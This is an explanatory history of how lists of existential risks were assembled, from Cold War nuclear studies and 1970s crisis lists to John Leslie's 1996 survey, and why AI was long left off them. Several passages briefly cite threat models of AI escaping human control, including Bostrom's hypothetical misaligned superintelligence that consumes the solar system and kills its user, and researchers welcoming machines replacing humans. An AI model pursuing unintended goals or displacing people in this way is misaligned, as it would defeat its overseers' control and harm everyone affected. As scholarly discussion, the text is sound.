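# How catalogues of existential risk were assembled and how AI entered them

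## What a catalogue of existential risk is

A catalogue of existential risk is a list of dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Scientists, philosophers, charitable foundations and governments have compiled such lists from the Cold War onwards, and common entries include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). *Extinction of the human species* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, separates threats that arise without human help, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, from threats that human activity causes or spreads, such as climate change, disease, nuclear war and AI. The division takes judgement, and natural pandemics, for example, are in the human group because the way people live and mix spreads them.

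### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would fare. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes six categories. Personal risks include a stolen car (endurable) and a fatal crash (terminal), and local risks include a recession in one country (endurable) and a genocide (terminal). Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover from it or cope with it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

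A terminal risk need not kill. Bostrom counted a lifetime in prison as terminal for an individual, and by the same reasoning a civilisation could survive and still lose its future. A disaster is not existential if humanity can recover from it. Bostrom thought that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible but endurable, and that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not thwart humanity permanently. Judgements like the second depend on the scientific evidence available at the time. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling from 2022 in which such a war could kill more than two billion people through crop failure, and a rival team's work that predicts much less soot and milder effects. Even after two billion deaths, the survivors might rebuild, so Bostrom's verdict may stand, though it is less secure than it was in 2002.

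In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction alone is not an adequate test, though it would be a simpler one. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. Evolving into another species is not a disaster, and on this analysis even replacement by AI need not be one if the successor is intelligent and able to feel. Some outcomes also seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a collapse to subsistence from which advanced civilisation never returns.

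Greaves then considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the future's value. Under this definition, people living under a new world dictatorship could not know whether a catastrophe had happened, because they could not know whether the dictatorship would last. Greaves therefore leans towards defining it as a loss of *expected* value, which weights each possible future by its probability. This approach assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral philosophers dispute. The people who use the term most have not settled on a definition.

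Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 17.4 million to 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of everyone then alive, according to estimates cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh. That makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's measure but not by the foundation's.

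A hazard is the event or process that starts the harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets a hazard grow into a catastrophe. Disaster planners add a third term, exposure. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, uses it for the people, housing and infrastructure in hazard-prone areas. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, explain the distinction with a supervolcano. The eruption is the hazard, the failure of farming around the world is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them is the exposure.

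Most catalogues list risks by initial cause, with one entry for nuclear war, another for AI, and so on. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach". Researchers who use it trace the chain from trigger to disaster, for instance from nuclear war to burning cities, to soot in the stratosphere, to famine, and then look for a link to break. Beard and Torres object that this works only where few chains lead to disaster and each is simple enough to model. Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, add that it is unhelpful to concentrate on explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once. They argue that small shocks have in the past destabilised societies that were already vulnerable. A cause-based list has no obvious entry for such cases.

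An anthropogenic risk is one that human activity creates. Bostrom's earliest example of an anthropogenic existential risk is the first atomic explosion, because some scientists had worried that it might "ignite" the atmosphere. According to the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, the physicist Edward Teller had this fear in 1942. Moynihan notes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) that work on the bomb went ahead regardless. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because the people who set it off did not know that for certain. He is using subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes an event will happen, given what they know.

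For some hazards, records constrain estimates of the risk. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one of that size will strike in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that natural hazards together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any given year. The risk scholar Seth Baum cautions that early humans had no modern civilisation that could collapse, so their survival is a poor guide to what the same shocks would do now.

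Engineered pathogens and AI have no such record. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who think extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, alongside Ord, who gives 1 in 30 for this century. They do disagree, but their estimates also cover different outcomes. The figure in Ord's table, which Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reproduces, is for any existential catastrophe, including those that leave survivors, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie were judging only extinction.

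A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom imagined someone asking one to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its makers did not intend, but it is not malicious.

### How extinction became thinkable

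Nobody could compile a list of existential risks before people thought of human extinction as something that could happen in the ordinary course of nature. Stories about the end of the world are very old, but Moynihan distinguishes them from extinction. In an apocalypse, the end has a moral meaning, and gods, souls or a renewed creation outlast it. After extinction, the physical universe carries on with nobody in it. Ancient philosophers such as Lucretius, writing around 50 BC, could describe the death of humankind without conceiving of extinction in this sense, because they believed that nature eventually replaces whatever it loses. Seventeenth-century astronomers accepted that whole planets could perish, but most assumed that others like ours would form elsewhere.

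Beard and Torres give four reasons why the modern idea came so late. One is that naturalists long doubted that any species could die out. When the English naturalist John Ray saw fossils that matched no known animal, he supposed the animals still lived in some unexplored region. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier made that position untenable by showing that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America came from mammoths and mastodons. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

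The extinction of mammoths did not by itself show most scholars that humans could die out too, because they placed humanity outside nature. In Beard and Torres's account, Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) removed that separation. Moynihan, however, argues that early evolutionary theory came with so much faith in progress that Victorians worried more about humanity degenerating than about its dying out. Beard and Torres's third reason is that religious teaching about the last days dominated the subject until the nineteenth century.

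Their fourth reason, the one most relevant to catalogues, is that until the second half of the twentieth century the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe slowly runs out of usable energy. That was too remote to worry about. Individual scholars did study single dangers. In 1773, for example, the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the odds of a comet striking the Earth. But from the 1830s scientists came to prefer a steady, stable cosmos, and explanations involving great catastrophes fell into disrepute for over a century. Beard and Torres note that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian standpoint, but the only means he had in mind was a universal refusal to have children.

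Nuclear weapons changed this. In Moynihan's account, they made extinction a matter of policy for the first time. Natural catastrophes became credible again later. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight, and the rediscovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most scientists. Beard and Torres argue that the asteroid theory also made human-caused extinction easier to believe, since soot from burning cities could darken the sky in the same way.

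Historians tell this story differently. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, begins with the Presocratic philosophers of ancient Greece, in whom Moynihan finds only cycles of loss and return. The disagreement depends largely on whether an extinction has to be permanent to count. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticizes Moynihan for presenting the history as a triumph of Enlightenment reason without ever using the word "eugenics". The criticism has some merit, since Beard and Torres describe H. G. Wells, who wrote an essay called "The Extinction of Man", as a noted eugenicist, and find racial prejudice in two of the best-known environmental warnings of the 1940s.

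### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date existential risk research as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which also sorted catastrophes by outcome into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. They divide what followed into three waves. The first wave drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, and on a utilitarianism that counts the well-being of everyone who will ever live. Its members hoped for a vast, technologically advanced future, but the technologies they feared most, especially AI and nanotechnology, were the ones they needed to reach it. They mostly used lists of risks grouped by cause.

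The next wave developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find, by evidence and argument, the ways of doing the most good. Many of them adopted longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. They brought the field money and a way of choosing between dangers. They weighed a problem's importance, its tractability (how far extra work would help) and its neglectedness (how little money and work it already received). Many of them ranked AI first on these grounds, but Beard and Torres stress that this did not necessarily mean they thought AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. A risk could rank highly because extra money would do the most good there.

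The third wave is systems-based. Its researchers, many of them from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, study vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards, and have built classification schemes around all three. They do not share a single ethical theory, and on AI they have paid more attention to nearer-term problems such as malicious use.

Beard and Torres heavily qualify this scheme. They write that the waves are not schools, and that many scholars have moved between them without feeling any great change of mind. The waves also overlap, and longtermism and systems thinking were both dominant when Beard and Torres wrote their account, which stops at 2020. They place themselves in the third wave, so they write as participants when they describe the other two as narrow, though they credit both longtermism and systems thinking with valuable insights.

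### Four questions for any catalogue

Beard and Torres describe the field that assembled these catalogues as overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, and concentrated at a few wealthy universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. They add that they partly fit this description themselves. They think the field's makeup has led it to give some dangers more attention and others less.

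A catalogue's inclusion criterion is the test, stated or implied, that a hazard must pass to be listed. It may concern severity, such as a threshold of deaths, or mechanism. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 United Nations report whose compilers looked for hazards that could, given the right vulnerabilities, set off cascades ending in global catastrophe. Some compilers instead ask whether anything can be done about a hazard. Probability is an awkward test because, on the usual rules for subjective probability, nobody should give any outcome a chance of exactly zero, so somebody has to pick a cut-off.

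Bostrom left supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, loss of biodiversity and several other hazards off his list of sudden extinctions because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction, but he kept the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review covers supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and biodiversity loss. It reports scepticism among researchers that a single eruption or the loss of species would end humanity. According to the review, a gamma-ray burst could make the Earth uninhabitable by stripping away much of the ozone layer, but stellar explosions of that kind happen nearby only once every 250 to 500 million years.

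Compilers who list "AI" as a risk may mean any of several dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports three routes to catastrophe: people could use AI to wage more destructive wars, AI could speed up other dangerous sciences, or its makers could lose control of a system more capable than they are. AI's absence from an early list needs explaining, because the idea of dangerous machines was already old. Samuel Butler wrote about a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines in 1863, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave humans far behind.

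## Cold War studies and the crisis lists of 1969 to 1979

### Studies of a single danger

The first scientific studies of global catastrophe dealt with one danger at a time, and in the 1940s and 1950s that was usually the nuclear bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air, a danger physicists could check by calculation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first test. For the fire to spread, nitrogen nuclei in the air would have to fuse and release energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away. They assumed generous reaction rates and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to Beard and Torres, scientists quickly dismissed the danger, but Teller and his colleagues recommended further work because their argument was complicated and had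 little experimental support.

Fallout was harder to dismiss. The geneticist Hermann Muller won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for discovering that radiation causes mutations. In 1955 he joined the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists in a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", killing a minority at once and the majority slowly, through disease. They admitted that nobody knew how far the radioactive particles would travel, so they gave no numerical estimate. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the bomb project, followed the manifesto with the Pugwash Conferences on science and world affairs, which began in 1957. Other veterans of the project had already founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock.

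Beard and Torres call these people "concerned scientists" and criticise their reasoning. The scientists tended to oppose measures that would soften a disaster, such as civil defence, partly because they doubted that such measures would work and partly because they feared they would compete with efforts to make science itself safer. They therefore focused on the cause of a disaster and seldom considered the society it would hit.

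By the early 1980s some scientists feared the soot from a nuclear war more than the fallout. The Alvarezes' asteroid hypothesis had given them a mechanism, dust that blocks sunlight, at a time when many geologists still thought the apparent mass extinctions in the fossil record were just gaps in it. Studies of large volcanic eruptions also suggested that this could happen. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three co-authors modelled how soot from firestorms would block sunlight and published their results in *Science* in 1983. Turco called the outcome "nuclear winter". Beard and Torres write that the asteroid hypothesis spurred this research "in part".

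Before the journal article appeared, Sagan wrote the cover story of the magazine *Parade* for 30 October 1983, telling readers that human extinction was a real possibility. In an article for policymakers in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) discussed cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He also estimated how many people would never be born if humanity went extinct. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about a hundred years, and ten million years of survival, which is typical of a successful species. Five billion people replaced a hundred thousand times gives some 500 trillion. Sagan wrote that the stakes were therefore a million times greater in a war that caused extinction than in one that killed "only" hundreds of millions. The argument depends on counting people who would never be born as part of the loss.

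The campaign seems to have reached politicians. Beard and Torres report that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation, although a compliment between heads of state is weak evidence of what influenced either of them.

### From single dangers to lists of crises

The lists of many dangers came from a different group, mostly planners, forecasters and systems theorists. The study of the future was becoming an academic field in the United States, and its practitioners were sometimes modest about it. According to *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the Commission on the Year 2000, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell, wanted its views to be taken only as conjecture and believed the field was still in its infancy.

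The biophysicist John Platt's essay *What We Must Do*, published in *Science* in November 1969, ranked the crises facing humanity by their intensity and the time left to deal with them. *Christian Biopolitics*, by the theologian Kenneth Cauthen, reprints a passage in which Platt compared the human race to a rocket on its launching pad, which might blow up before anyone could steer it. Platt wrote that the strains of the next decade "may kill us all". Yet he called himself an optimist and defined the task as raising the chance of surviving the next ten years by some measurable amount. Philosophers came to write about existential risk in a similar way thirty years later, though Platt was thinking of only one decade.

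Much of the essay proposes what to do. Platt wanted new research centres, on the scale of Los Alamos or the RAND Corporation, where people from many disciplines would work full-time on the crises. He thought scientists underrated "social inventions" such as opinion polls, Keynesian economics and game theory. He and Karl Deutsch had studied some 40 achievements in social science to see how fast they took effect, and he claimed that more than half of the major social innovations since 1940 had spread or had large effects in under 12 years. He classed computers and automation, like oral contraceptives, as "sociotechnical inventions" and admired how quickly people had adopted them. He suggested task forces on peace-keeping mechanisms, biotechnology, game theory, social indicators and several other subjects, but none on the control of machines.

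The geneticist Joshua Lederberg answered Platt in a newspaper column. He passed quickly over the crises, which he called a "gloomy inventory", and mainly doubted Platt's model, the Manhattan Project. That project had started from the false belief that Hitler was racing to build an atomic bomb, so it produced brilliant technical answers to a problem that did not exist. Anyone ranking crises for a crash programme could make the same mistake. Lederberg still liked the social inventions and proposed one himself, an amended family allowance to discourage large families, because overpopulation was "near the top of anyone's list of social problems". He saw no need to argue for that. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, published the year before Platt's essay, had warned that hundreds of millions would starve.

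The systems theorist Hasan Özbekhan drew up a much longer list in 1970 for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists, diplomats and officials. It has 49 entries, which he called Continuous Critical Problems. Open Future New Zealand's *Continuous Critical Problems* reproduces them all. The list begins with explosive population growth and includes malnutrition, uncontrolled urban spread, the alienation of youth, obsolete law enforcement and the fragmented monetary system. Several entries are about weapons and war, but none is about extinction. In a note under the list, Özbekhan described the entries as general labels in no particular order and said that the true list must be many times longer.

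Very few of the 49 problems are hazards. Many are closer to vulnerabilities, such as the insufficient authority of international agencies or the lack of any agreed alternative to present trends. Özbekhan called the problems continuous because the conditions that produce them persist, and he thought that fixing one in isolation could make others worse. The last entry is people's poor understanding of the other 48. Computers do not appear. The nearest entries are number 7, on the spread of mechanisation and bureaucracy into "almost all human activity", and number 44, on the growing tendency to be satisfied with technological solutions. Both concern people's habits rather than machines that might act against people.

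The club's Executive Committee read the proposal but funded a different study. According to Futures Garden's *Continuous Critical Problems* (2026), an unsigned page of notes, it preferred the work of Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a computer simulation, whereas Özbekhan had wanted to bring people together to work through the problems. The simulation modelled how quantities affect one another over time, such as more people needing more food, or more industry using up resources faster. The result was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if five trends continued unchanged: population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and the depletion of resources.

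The change of method also changed what could count as a danger. A simulation needs quantities that can be measured and projected forward. Pollution provides these, but the alienation of youth and outdated political structures are hard to express in that form. Sudden events, such as a nuclear war or a machine becoming cleverer than its makers, are also hard to simulate because they are not trends. Futures Garden adds that the club never returned to Özbekhan's framework. The club did keep some of his outlook, however. Its Executive Committee wrote in a commentary on *The Limits to Growth* that no combination of purely technical, economic or legal measures would bring substantial improvement. The Union of International Associations includes the commentary in *Acknowledgement of the universe of problems*, part of its encyclopedia of world problems.

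International officials also made lists, and the entries overlap considerably. On United Nations Day in 1970, Secretary-General U Thant listed the arms race, the gap between rich and poor nations, the population explosion, urban growth, drugs and the alienation of youth, and said that the survival of a civilised society seemed to be at stake. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science, named 12 major world problems for its 1977 to 1982 plan.

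Staff work for governments could be more systematic. UIA describes a 1977 US National Science Foundation study, *Assessment of Future National and International Problems*, which started with 1,000 problems and cut them to 100, then 50, then 20. After a "final sort and aggregation", six went to the President. UIA complains that the study never mentions the other 994 again, however important they were to the people they affected. More generally, UIA argues that official attempts to identify the major problems follow political expediency or the purposes of a particular agency. The complaint has some force. A President can attend to very few things, and a filter of this kind probably favours problems that already have a department and a constituency, which intelligent machines did not have in 1977.

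### The Village Voice list of 1975

Journalists also made lists. In 1975 the New York weekly The Village Voice published *The 10 Most Likely Real-Life Catastrophes*, which gives each entry a probability, a possible magnitude and a timetable. In form, it is closer to a modern catalogue than anything Platt's or Özbekhan's admirers at the United Nations produced.

| Catastrophe | Probability | Possible magnitude | Timetable |
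|---|---|---|---|
| Weather warfare | Uncertain | Elimination of mankind | ? |
| Accidental climate change (cold) | Good | Hundreds of millions dead | Immediate future |
| Accidental climate change (heat) | Fair to good | Hundreds of millions dead, up to elimination of mankind | 25 to 250 years |
| Destruction of the ozone shield | Highly uncertain | Elimination of all life | Starting now |
| Peacetime nuclear calamity | Uncertain | Elimination of higher forms of life | At least 40 years |
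| New killer virus | Remote | Hundreds of millions dead | Any time |
| Earthquakes | 100 per cent | 560,000 or more deaths | Any time |
| Hurricanes | 100 per cent | 1 million deaths | Any time |
| Massive famine | Almost a certainty | 50 million deaths a year | This year? |
| Steady-state anarchy | Good | Universal | 20 to 100 years |

The compilers seem to have chosen whatever scientists were warning about that a reader might not have heard before. They cannot have selected the ten most likely catastrophes, as the headline claims, because they included a new virus with a probability of "remote" and weather warfare with a question mark for a date. They did not select by severity either, since they included an earthquake killing 560,000 people in Tokyo and a storm surge killing a million in Bangladesh, both far below the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković later proposed as the threshold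 for a global catastrophe. The text refers to "a dozen" calamities but describes ten.

That would explain the strangest omission, nuclear war. The Village Voice names four kinds of warfare that could permanently alter the planet, but it skips chemical, biological and nuclear warfare as too familiar to need explaining and devotes the entry to weather warfare. The evidence for weather warfare was real but limited. Senate hearings in 1974 had revealed that the United States seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh trail from 1967 to 1972 to soften the roads, and rainfall in some areas apparently rose by 30 per cent. The article then discusses steering hurricanes, causing earthquakes and cutting a hole in the ozone layer above an enemy's territory. It also cites Teller, who had once worried about igniting the atmosphere, as saying that a weather war would be the "last" war.

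The article lists both cooling and warming. The climatologist Reid Bryson thought that dust and smoke from human activity were blocking sunlight, and that a fall of about 2°C in the average temperature could begin a new ice age. The argument for warming relied mainly on the heat given off by human energy use. By one calculation, if this heat kept growing exponentially, after 250 years it would equal the heat absorbed from the sun, and the average temperature would have risen from 14°C to 88°C. Carbon dioxide comes third, as a blanket that might make the other heat worse. The article was right to list warming, but it treated the main cause as a secondary one. It rated cooling as more likely, without any way to decide between Bryson and his opponents.

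Estimates at the time were that the chemicals in aerosol cans and refrigerators would deplete the ozone layer by three to six per cent, and that a five per cent loss would cause 8,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. The article extrapolates from those figures to the end of all life, whereas Bostrom classed the same danger as endurable in 2002. The article's forecast of famine was more definite. It drew on projections by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel that starvation in South Asia would kill five to seven million children a year in the first decade and 20 to 30 million a year by the third, but no famine on that scale occurred.

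The last entry, steady-state anarchy, is a possible result of the others. In the article's scenario, mass hunger brings military governments to power, and they raid richer countries or threaten them with a nuclear bomb hidden in a freighter in New York harbour. Nations end up plundering one another for food, then break down into something like a "post-industrial Stone Age". The condition is called steady because it would last. If it were permanent, it would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, although it appears in the article as a political forecast, with no mention of humanity's potential.

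### Asimov's five classes

Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Torres call it the first book-length work of non-fiction on possible existential catastrophes. Asimov sorted disasters by how much they would destroy. Kirkus Reviews' *A Choice of Catastrophes*, a notice from the year of publication, sets out the scheme:

- First-class catastrophes affect the whole universe and would end life anywhere, as when usable energy runs out.
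- Second-class ones strike the solar system, the likeliest being the sun's swelling into a red giant.
- In the third class the Earth itself suffers, for instance through a new ice age, or through melting and flooding.
- The fourth class would destroy the human race. Thermonuclear war belongs here.
- The fifth would wipe out civilisation and leave a few survivors, as a result of overpopulation, pollution, exhausted resources or war.

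The scheme gives every disaster a place, which makes it more orderly than anything else of the decade. It also lets the compiler fill a book with dangers that need no attention, such as the death of the sun in seven billion years and an ice age several thousand years off. Asimov thought the urgent matters were nuclear war and the fifth-class problems, which are largely those in Özbekhan's list and in *The Limits to Growth*. The Kirkus reviewer also mentions recombinant DNA, but no machines. The reviewer found the book's optimism strained, since Asimov trusted science and reason to see humanity through without much evidence of how they would.

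A class can include hazards that its inventor never considered, so an AI that killed everyone would fit the fourth class without any change to the scheme. Lists organized by cause are less flexible, because someone has to think of each cause before it can be added.

### Why machines stayed off the lists

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already described the problem of misaligned AI in *Science* in May 1960, more than forty years before Bostrom's solar-system calculator. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. His article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", argued that machines that learn can arrive at strategies their programmers did not foresee, and that they work so fast that people may discover the mistake too late to stop it. People should therefore be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they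 really want.

I. J. Good's 1965 paper describing the intelligence explosion also made a forecast. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent" machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A compiler at the Village Voice could have taken both the probability and the timetable from that paper alone.

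Obscurity does not explain the gap very well. Wiener had published in the same journal nine years before Platt's essay appeared there, and Platt included "feedback theory", Wiener's own subject, in his list of great achievements but did not take up Wiener's warning. Remoteness does not explain the gap well either, since compilers included topics as distant as heat death and a 250-year forecast of waste heat.

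Disappointment with AI may also explain why it is missing from the lists of 1975 and 1979. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen well short of its promises. But that report cannot explain why Özbekhan's 1970 proposal has no entry for AI either.

Robots had run amok in many novels and films, and this association with science fiction probably made the subject easier to laugh at. It is not clearly a better explanation, though, because man-made plagues were just as familiar from fiction and the Village Voice included one.

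It is more plausible that compilers saw computers as equipment. Platt counted them among the inventions that help a society solve its problems, and *The Limits to Growth* used one to make its forecast. Writers who did worry about computers worried about dependence and breakdown. *The Coming Dark Age (revisited)*, by the Italian engineer Roberto Vacca, has chapters on large systems getting out of control, paralysed traffic and failing communications. His chapter on computers is titled "Unjustified Hopes and Fears", which suggests that he thought both the enthusiasts and the alarmists had exaggerated. Someone who sees a computer as a component will ask what happens when it stops working, whereas Wiener asked about a machine that works very well.

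The virus is the most useful comparison because it is so close. Genetic engineering had caused no disaster by 1975, and the Village Voice rated the danger as remote. But in July 1974 leading researchers, speaking through the US National Academy of Sciences, had asked for a voluntary worldwide ban on some kinds of DNA experiment, and they were due to meet in February 1975 to decide what to do next. The article's entry on the virus reports both the request and the planned meeting. Institutions or named experts were also raising the alarm about several other dangers in the article: the Academy's president about plutonium, Bryson about cooling, and the head of the National Hurricane Center about storm surges.

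Computing had no comparable organised alarm. Its professionals did argue around 1970 about their social responsibilities, but largely over what employers and governments did with the machines. The lack of an organised alarm seems to have kept AI off the lists. This is an inference, since compilers seldom explain an omission, but it fits the entries better than the alternatives do. Wiener and Good, who had stated the danger most clearly, were in no position to lead a campaign. Wiener had died in 1964, and Good had opened his paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

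## John Leslie's survey of extinction risks, 1996

In 1996 John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, included computers in a list of things that could wipe out humanity, although the people who built computers had still raised no organised alarm about them. Leslie (1996), in *The End of the World*, spends two chapters on the hazards, one on judging how likely they are, and another on why human history should continue at all. Much of the rest defends an argument from probability theory that humanity may have less time left than people think. Leslie's publisher called the book the first comprehensive survey, though Asimov's came earlier. Asimov's book ranged as far as the death of the universe, whereas Leslie mainly asked what might kill everyone in the next five centuries. Beard and Torres name Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees as the most notable forerunners of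 existential risk research.

### What Leslie listed

The engineer Ronald Bracewell set out the full list in his review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), in Times Higher Education.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Well-known risks | Nuclear, biological and chemical war; disease; pollution; greenhouse warming; loss of the ozone layer |
| Neglected natural disasters | Asteroids and comets; volcanoes; a nearby supernova or other explosion in space; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
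| Neglected man-made disasters | Genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of another vital technology, perhaps in farming; refusal to raise children; two kinds of physics experiment; attack by extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| Risks from philosophy | Threats connected with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

A month before the book came out, Leslie explained many of these risks in a newspaper article, *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996). He warned that an aggressor could make new diseases by gene splicing and rely on a vaccine that might then fail. Deadly new diseases could also arise naturally. When the rabbit disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every thousand infected animals. He worried less about ozone loss causing skin cancer than about its effects on ocean plankton and other living things,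 which can't be protected with sunburn cream. He also feared that warming could release methane from the ground and the seabed, which would cause more warming.

Leslie seems to have included anything that could conceivably kill everyone, a test that the Village Voice's earthquake in Tokyo would have failed. Bracewell raises the objection that people in emptier regions would survive pollution, and reports Leslie's answer that some of its effects are global. Leslie listed hazards even when they were improbable, and twice allowed for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

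Leslie included even unlikely accidents in physics experiments. In one scenario, a particle accelerator makes a lump of quark matter that converts everything it touches into more quark matter until it has consumed the Earth. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays would have started this long ago if it were possible. Leslie replied that cosmic rays would make only tiny lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they met enough matter to grow. In the other scenario, an experiment pushes a field that fills all of space into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying the galaxy. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, thought this danger plainly imaginary and complained that Leslie piled up his scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility". The complaint is fair, though someone estimating the total risk of extinction has a reason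 to count unlikely causes too.

### Philosophy as a danger

Leslie's most unusual entries are ideas. One is Schopenhauer's view that life is not worth living. Another is negative utilitarianism, whose adherents care only about reducing suffering and so might welcome a painless end to humanity. A third is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Leslie presumably listed it because theorists who call the selfish choice rational are giving poor advice to nuclear powers.

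His main target was a more respectable view, which he attributed to many philosophers, that ethics is a way of reducing conflict among whatever people there are. On that view, people who will never exist cannot have a right to be born, so the end of all intelligent life need not be a tragedy. Reilly reports that Leslie also attacked John Rawls, whose theory of justice as fairness gives no reason to prefer a large population to a small one, or even to none. Sagan had counted the unborn among the losses of a nuclear war, and Leslie went further by treating the refusal to count them as a threat in itself.

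A doctrine is closer to a vulnerability than to a direct killer such as a virus, since leaders who accept it have less reason to pay for prevention. Leslie joked that calling it a threat meant assuming "that anyone listened to philosophers". Attitudes could also cause extinction without any disaster. According to Reilly, Leslie calculated that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate.

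### How computers got onto the list

In his article, Leslie discussed nanotechnology before turning to computers. He thought tiny self-copying machines might one day smother the planet in "grey goo", but probably not for two or three centuries. He saw full-sized computers as the nearer threat, for three reasons. They controlled nuclear weapons "to a degree kept secret from us". They ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. Finally, people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans within a century, and several suggested that it might be good if computers then replaced all humans.

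The first two reasons resemble the worries about dependence and breakdown that writers such as Vacca had in the 1970s. According to Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, Leslie later defended his claims about computers against the philosopher Quentin Smith by citing press forecasts about the year-2000 date problem. The most extreme forecast was that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and whole societies would be paralysed. No such collapse occurred. Even that forecast fell well short of extinction, so a computer breakdown meets Leslie's own test only where the computers control something like a nuclear arsenal.

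Replacement by machines clearly meets it. Leslie did not name the researchers in his article, but the best candidate is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Charles Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), published in Wired four months earlier, reported that Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace people, and that he welcomed the prospect. He was not the only one, since *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, describes a group of thinkers who wholeheartedly advocated a future of intelligence without bodies. Leslie also wrote that at least one expert had announced that he was working towards replacement. This may also have been Moravec, but the description could fit someone else.

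These researchers argued that computers could be happier, longer-lived and cleverer than humans. Leslie objected on philosophical grounds that it was far from clear that any computer, however clever, would be conscious, and that a successor without consciousness would have no life worth living. Greaves later attached the same condition to replacement by AI.

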